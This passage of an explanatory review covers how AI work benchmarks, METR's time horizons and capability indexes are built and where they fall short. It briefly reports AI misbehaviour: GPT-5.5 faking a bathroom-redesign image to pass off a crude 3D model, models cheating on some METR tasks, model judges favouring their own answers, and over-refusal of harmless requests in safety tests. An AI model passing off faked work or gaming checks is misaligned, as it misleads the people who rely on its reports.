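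Graders from the relevant occupations rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers plan to make later versions of the benchmark more interactive.

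The irrelevant files in APEX-Agents partly address the same problem, though Brand and Burnham say they can't judge how realistic the artificial mess is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) instead gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on Epoch's rubric. Hong (2026) ran a further test of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One research organisation is a tiny sample of workplaces, but Epoch can judge the results by its own working standards.

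### Selecting work that can be graded

The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. Its designers excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web page. These choices favour work that someone can look at or listen to. Mazeika and colleagues say that filtering changed the mix only slightly and that the projects take about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. The similar length is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the mix of skills is representative.

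APEX-Agents has a bias like that of Humanity's Last Exam. While writing tasks, its contributors could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to be harder. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the contributors hadn't used, had the two best scores. Grok 4, which they also hadn't used, did worse than all three models they had used, so the selection can't explain the whole ranking. But the selection makes the low scores a doubtful guide to how often agents fail at ordinary banking or legal tasks.

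Someone also has to check that people can do the tasks. For APEX-Agents, experts who hadn't seen the tasks worked through 96 of them and found minor problems in 10%. The designers corrected these and looked for similar faults elsewhere. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examines whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from other tests, and finds that they don't form a factor of their own.

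### When experts disagree

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners by coin toss would score 50%. When new experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, 23% of their ratings favoured the model. A single grader's verdict is therefore weak evidence about a piece of work, though averaging over many graders reduces the noise in a model's overall score.

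Agreement between evaluators was much higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every AI deliverable that the evaluators had marked as successful, which is a better safeguard for a low score than the agreement figure. They expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

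Graders may also recognise whether a person or a particular model produced the work, and any views they hold about AI could then affect their choice. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### Language models as graders

OpenAI trained a model to imitate GDPval's expert graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The GDPval paper therefore still recommends human experts for grading.

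The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that overrated two newer models. The judge opens deliverables in real applications, and the Center set its passing threshold to match human verdicts on four older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are bad at operating such software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

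Model graders do better when they only have to check narrow facts. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 individual criteria. But it was also one of the models being tested, and it scored highest, so it may have favoured its own work. Vidgen and colleagues respond that the judge never sees how an agent worked, that specific criteria leave less room for favouritism, and that the judge wrongly passed only one of the 84 criteria they checked for its own work. That sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points, which would be larger than Gemini 3 Flash's one-point lead over GPT-5.2. The lead wasn't statistically significant even without accounting for bias.

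### What the dollar figures mean

The dollar figures attached to these benchmarks are the prices of the tasks. OpenAI values a GDPval task by multiplying the estimated working time by the occupation's median hourly wage. A score of 74% doesn't mean that AI could do 74% of the work behind the $3 trillion in wages. The public tasks touch 63% of the broad work activities in the government database, but only 14% of the specific tasks OpenAI counted there.

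Jobs also include many tasks that nobody would turn into a test. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession and the rest on meetings, messages, administration and similar tasks. Even within a benchmark, the share of projects an AI completes can differ from the share of their total value it earns. Manus completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects but earned only $1,720 of the possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded at cheaper projects.

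Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what that would save if a professional tries the model once and does the task alone when the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, w its win rate and H the time the professional would need without it. For GPT-5, M averages about 4.5 minutes, R 109 minutes, w 39% and H 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast. Without the review and the repairs, GPT-5 would be about 90 times as fast. Even a model that won every comparison would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. The estimate leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which would make the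 model less attractive, and the time firms already spend reviewing human work, which would make it more attractive.

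## What does it mean that an AI can do tasks of a given length?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index record how long each task takes a person, mainly to describe the work and price it. METR uses that time as the scale for a model's time horizon. The scale can cover both a ten-second question and a week-long project, so models released years apart can appear on one chart. Many people now cite that chart when arguing about how soon AI could take over long pieces of work, and they often infer more from it than METR measured.

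### How METR calculates a horizon

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that they combined three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The first set has 66 single-step software tasks that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer tasks in areas such as programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

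One of the longest tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without handling any payment twice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the instructions are 3,000 words long and that experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR has skilled people do a task and times them. The task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. If METR has no successful timing, it estimates the length.
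2. The model attempts each task several times, with tools for writing and running code. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80%.
5. METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

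The curve in step 3 has this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2.

### A worked example

On the original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so:

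β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

For a one-hour task, (60 / 289)^0.585 is 0.40, so the chance of success is 1 / 1.40, or about 71%. For a 24-hour task, (1,440 / 289)^0.585 is 2.56, so the chance of success is 1 / 3.56, or 28%.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Opus 4.5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
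| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is quite flat, since doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third. Modest gains in success rates therefore produce large gains in the horizon. If Opus 4.5's odds of success were one and a half times as high at every length, its success rate on tasks of nearly five hours would rise from 50% to 60%, and its horizon would double.

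A single curve can also fit badly at the ends. This one implies that Opus 4.5 would fail about 8% of four-minute tasks, but the 2025 paper found that even the leading models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks that short. The formula is therefore unreliable for working out a 99% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be seven seconds, far too short to be plausible.

### What a horizon doesn't tell you

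A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks took the people METR timed, not how long the model works. The model may need far less time or far more. GPT-5, for example, needed only minutes for GDPval tasks that take professionals hours. An agent that runs for days doesn't necessarily have a horizon of days, because it may achieve only what a person could do in an hour.

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so the horizon does not show that it can do tasks of that length reliably. That failure rate could come from a model that has an even chance of solving each task, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. The second model would be much more useful, because its user could learn which tasks to give it.

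Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for work that people need to rely on. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* also points out that a model that has nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% can still improve a lot at 80% or 95%. He is right that users need higher reliability, but a 50% horizon is easier to measure, because one lucky run or one faulty task moves the middle of the curve less than its ends. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need hundreds of tasks with almost no grading errors, and the audits of SWE-bench suggest that such tasks are hard to write.

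The choice of threshold matters less for the trend, since 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

The time horizon also applies only to the kinds of task METR used. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for other benchmarks. The horizons for operating a desktop by sight were tens of times shorter than those for software work, although they were growing at a similar rate. So a model with a five-hour horizon in programming may still fail at an office task that takes a person ten minutes.

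### The editions and their doubling times

The 2025 paper reported that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised its tasks and calculations several times.

| Edition | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 (March 2025, with models added until November 2025) | 170, of which 14 take a person 8 hours or more | 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023, 109 since 2024 |
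| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 228, of which 31 take 8 hours or more | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
| Correction (March 2026) | As in 1.1 | Recent models' horizons up to 20% shorter |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | New "TH2" tasks, some of them far longer | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. Time-horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The new estimates made the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed.

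METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster under the new edition, which shows how much a doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. A difference of that size between editions therefore isn't evidence that AI has sped up. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

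The 20% cut in the March correction equals only about a month of progress, since it is about a third of a doubling and the doubling time is 89 days.

These differences grow when forecasters extend the trend. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes between five and six doublings. If the trend continued, that would take about three years at 196 days per doubling, 1.7 years at 110 days and 1.4 years at 89 days.

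So far, forecasters who expected the slower rate have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 forum post, describes a forecast its author made when Opus 4.5 held the record. The median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The forecast and the November result refer to different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. "Can finish" also doesn't specify a success rate, which is 50% for METR's usual headline figure.

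The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from the same report and means growth of about ten times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after version 1.1 came out, gives a similar rate but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. The November figure shows no clear slowdown, but a line fitted to several years of models would take time to show one.

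### Too few long tasks

A horizon is easiest to estimate when a model solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it also solves many of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate drops. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but Lee couldn't tell whether progress had really accelerated because the interval was so wide. METR's David Rein also stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

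A few results in the middle of the curve can also change the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. That range had six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon noticeably by training it on those contests, even if the model got no better at other long tasks.

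METR has responded by adding long tasks. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate in the original edition and 2.3 times in version 1.1, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. But models improved faster than the task set. By mid-2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it published three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

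### Estimated times and unusual people

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. In the November edition, most of the human times are estimates. This is largely because measuring them is expensive. Having three people each do a 40-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $18,000, and some of them might fail. A reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that even the incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years.

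If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. But an error that grows with the length of the task does change the doubling time. Suppose models appear to have gone from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour one, which is four doublings. If the one-hour times are right but the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, there have been only three doublings, and the true doubling time is a third longer than it appeared.

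ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is a large error in an estimate of what a model can do today, but at the November rate it equals only a little over four months of progress.

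ErnestScribbler also found that METR's practice of ignoring people's failed attempts makes the horizons too short. If only the quickest people finish a task, their average time makes it look easier than it is. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the choice of people more broadly, arguing that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The 2025 paper contains evidence of how much the choice of people matters. In a small side experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore take a maintainer about 17 minutes to an hour.

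This means a manager shouldn't read a five-hour horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work. It is less clear that Witkin's objection undermines the trend. For that, people's recorded times would have to be off by a different factor on long tasks than on short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. He couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

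### Tidy tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's original tasks were tidier than most jobs, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. A program could grade all of them. The agent didn't have to deal with other agents, seldom had to conserve a limited resource, and could usually recover from a mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

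Kwa and colleagues tried to test whether this distorted the trend. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the agent has to look for information that nobody has pointed out. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to the neatest problems, but it isn't conclusive, because even the messiest tasks in the set were neat compared with the work in many jobs.

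The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models on skills that would help to automate AI research. It included open-ended tasks that no program can grade. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judge whether it is good enough to use. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments.

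*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the models did worse than people on the second task and that METR's staff considered none of their designs for the first task useful. That seems harsher than METR's own ratings, which the article also quotes. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The ratings show improvement, but two labels a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

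There are also few tasks of this kind, and METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Part of the difficulty is that the tasks don't fit the time-horizon method. A person may take a day to design an evaluation, but the result isn't simply right or wrong, and another day might not improve it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them.

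The headline trend is therefore based on different tasks from the work that forecasters most want to predict. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check, and METR can also collect and grade those tasks most easily. The week-long horizon is thus better evidence about long programming jobs with clear specifications than about choosing a research direction. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

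### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out cost. Two models can have the same horizon even if one spends ten times as much on each attempt. Pass-or-fail grading suits tasks with a clear end point, but much research aims to improve a result as far as the budget allows.

In July 2026 METR proposed a second measure for such work, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and people achieve more above it. METR expects this crossover because agents in its earlier tests often made quick, cheap gains on easy problems, then fell behind as the budget and the difficulty rose. The calculation converts human labour, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments into dollars.

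The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and the trial, 82 successive improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A fair comparison has to include those hours because an agent's cost also includes its failed attempts.

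METR then had six models work on the contest separately, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At the human price, a gain of about 1.3% costs $3,300, so the best agent could match people up to that point. For the full $10,000, people would be expected to gain about 4%, well over twice Opus 4.8's gain.

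The dollar figures are rough because the horizon depends directly on the human price, which METR stresses is very uncertain. If people needed $5,000 for each 1%, a model that gained between 1.3% and 1.5% would have a horizon of about $6,500 to $7,500. The trial may also have put the models at a disadvantage, because they started from code that people had already improved dozens of times. If the remaining gains cost people more than earlier ones did, $2,500 is too low.

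The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. That assessment is more favorable than the small speed gains suggest. But timing a run shows whether an idea worked, so the speedrun too tests a kind of research in which success is unusually easy to check.

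## Do benchmarks measure different abilities, and can they be combined into one index?

Models that do well on one kind of benchmark usually do well on the others, even though the benchmarks are labeled as tests of different abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. The number of abilities the tests actually measure affects how well a single number can sum up a model or show how fast AI is improving.

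### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined how well benchmark makers justify their labels. 29 experts read 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found problems with how the articles defined the ability in question, chose tasks and scored results, and concluded that these problems undermine many of the claims based on the scores.

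According to the review figures Zhu cites, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most readers therefore couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. The review's eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, keeping unrelated skills out of the test, choosing representative tasks and explaining why the results support the claim.

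Psychologists have long used correlations between tests as evidence of what each test measures. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of knowledge (discriminant validity).

### Fifty-three models on fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 labels, ran 53 models on all of them, and calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems from the main analysis, which left 48.

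The capability benchmarks mostly failed the second check. A reasoning test agreed with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test, and summarisation was the only exception. The researchers then tried to predict which questions each model would get right. Assuming that a model had separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test hardly improved the predictions over assuming one shared ability.

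Safety benchmarks had a different problem, as tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. The tests may still be well made, because "bias" or "safety" can cover several distinct things. The method could also detect a real difference between labels. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which penalise refusing harmless ones.

How a benchmark is scored also affected the rankings. Sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks only into those graded by a language model and all others, sharing a label no longer predicted higher agreement. Two benchmarks can therefore seem to confirm each other's results partly because they use the same kind of grader.

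A test can also measure something other than its stated subject. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

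These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, spelling and running speed would also be strongly correlated, because older children are better at both. Similarly, the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Their results held for older and newer models separately, but model size still varied within each group. The study also left out multi-step tasks, so it doesn't cover most agentic benchmarks.

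### Do economic tests stand apart?

Zhu did include agentic tests, using Artificial Analysis's July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of these count as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests in which an agent serves customers. Complete results were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting.

The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than expected from random data. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu adjusted for the models' release dates, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

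For the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained about 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Summarising the other scores with three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks. The three factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

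The two tests give different results because their standards differ. To pass the structural test with only 96 configurations, a second factor had to explain as much variation as 1.57 typical benchmarks, but it explained only as much as 0.91. A factor that weak can still improve predictions slightly. For example, a pupil's average mark is a good guide to their physics mark, but knowing that they are better at science than at languages makes the prediction a little more accurate.

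This doesn't show that economic benchmarks add something unique, because the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the predictions for GDPval could use Terminal-Bench scores. A stricter test would hide all four economic benchmarks at once.

Earlier studies that Zhu cites found three factors among 27 tasks and eight among 44 benchmarks, so the number of abilities found depends partly on which models and tests researchers include and how they count factors. One number captures most of the difference between models, but someone with a particular use in mind still needs the separate scores. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, so a buyer choosing between models released around the same time learns less from the overall ranking than the high correlations suggest.

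### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If most benchmarks reflect a common ability, it should be possible to estimate that ability even when models have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that does this by "stitching" together nearly 40 benchmarks. Its method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The usual formula is:

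S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here S is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To work backwards from a score to an ability, rearrange the formula:

θ − b = ln(S / (1 − S)) / a

Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1. A weak model has taken only the easy test and scored 50%, while a strong model has taken only the hard test and scored 73%. We can't tell from these scores how far apart the models are, because we don't yet know how much harder the second test is.

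An intermediate model that has taken both tests supplies the link. It scored 88% on the easy test, so its ability is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2 units, above that test's difficulty. It scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it about 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, all the other values follow:

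| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| Intermediate | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Strong | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

The strong model is 4 units above the weak one, although they have no test in common. But this result depends on the intermediate model's scores. If its developer had trained it on the hard test's questions and it had scored 50% instead of 27%, the hard test would seem only 2 units harder than the easy one, and the strong model's estimated ability would drop from 4 to 3. Epoch's index has many models linking its benchmarks, so one misleading score matters less, but the index could still be distorted if many developers trained their models for certain tests.

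Scores near 0% or 100% are poor for linking benchmarks to each other. Going from 50% to 53% on a test raises estimated ability by 0.12 units, while going from 95% to 98% raises it by 0.95. A few errors in the answer key of a nearly saturated test could therefore greatly change the estimate.

The real index estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included.

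A single index value corresponds to very different scores on different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142 at its medium effort setting. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics contest, but 19% on FrontierMath.

Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also warns that a specialised model may get a low general value despite being very capable in its field. Separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help with this. For example, a model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160.

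### Other ways to build an index

Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, which is easier to understand but changes scale whenever the tests change. In the example above, the intermediate model's average on the two tests is 57.5%. Suppose the makers replace the easy test with a new one of difficulty 5, on which the model scores 5%. Its average drops to 16%, although the model hasn't changed. Under Epoch's method, its ability would still be 2.

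The two methods also weight benchmarks differently. The makers of an average choose how much each benchmark counts, so they can give more weight to work they consider important. Epoch's weights depend on how informative each benchmark is about the common ability. This is sensible for ranking models in general, but a test of a valuable but unusual skill may count for little because its scores don't follow the common pattern.

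An average is easier to keep stable between revisions. Epoch recalculates every value when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch's method also can't use Elo ratings directly, because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

METR has its own capability index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix of their November update. Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, AECI, combines public and internal benchmarks, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

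### Are the steps equal?

An index can rank models, but measuring the speed of progress also requires a one-point gain to represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, just as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Scoring six out of ten on a mathematics test instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. A given difference in Elo ratings corresponds to a particular chance of winning a comparison, but not to a particular difference in ability.

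Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal rises in ability multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same amount. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This is a clear definition of an equal step, but others are possible.

With a slope of 1, the formula can also be written as:

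S = A / (A + D), where A = e^θ and D = e^b

This version makes exactly the same predictions for every model and test, but it measures ability by A instead of θ. Suppose the best model's θ rises by one unit a year:

| Year | Ability as θ | Ability as A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 |

Progress is steady in the second column and accelerates rapidly in the third. Both columns fit the benchmark scores equally well, so no score could show which is right.

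The same thing happens with real measures. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year on the index would mean exponential growth in the time horizon, which would become about eight times as long each year.

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of scale. If one company took a year to get from one level to another, and a second company covered the same range in six months, the second was twice as fast on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. A sharp break in a trend is also harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gentle curve is, because a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but can't create a sharp break in it. With only a few models on a chart, though, it may be hard to tell a sharp break from a curve.

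### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index made from mathematics tests, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of line and curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

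Progress on the first three measures had accelerated since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the earlier kinds. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration may have gone undetected.

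The agreement among the three measures is less convincing than it seems, because they aren't independent. FrontierMath, for instance, contributes to both the general index and the mathematics index. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people design benchmarks around what current models can do, so the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons may come from a shared measurement flaw.

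That objection would be hard to rule out using benchmarks alone. But WeirdML V2 also gives some reason to think that the acceleration was real and limited to certain skills. Reasoning models were trained in an identifiably different way, and the clearest gains came on the kinds of task that this training suited best. These results are not enough to show that AI ability in general improved faster.

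### METR's assessment of Anthropic

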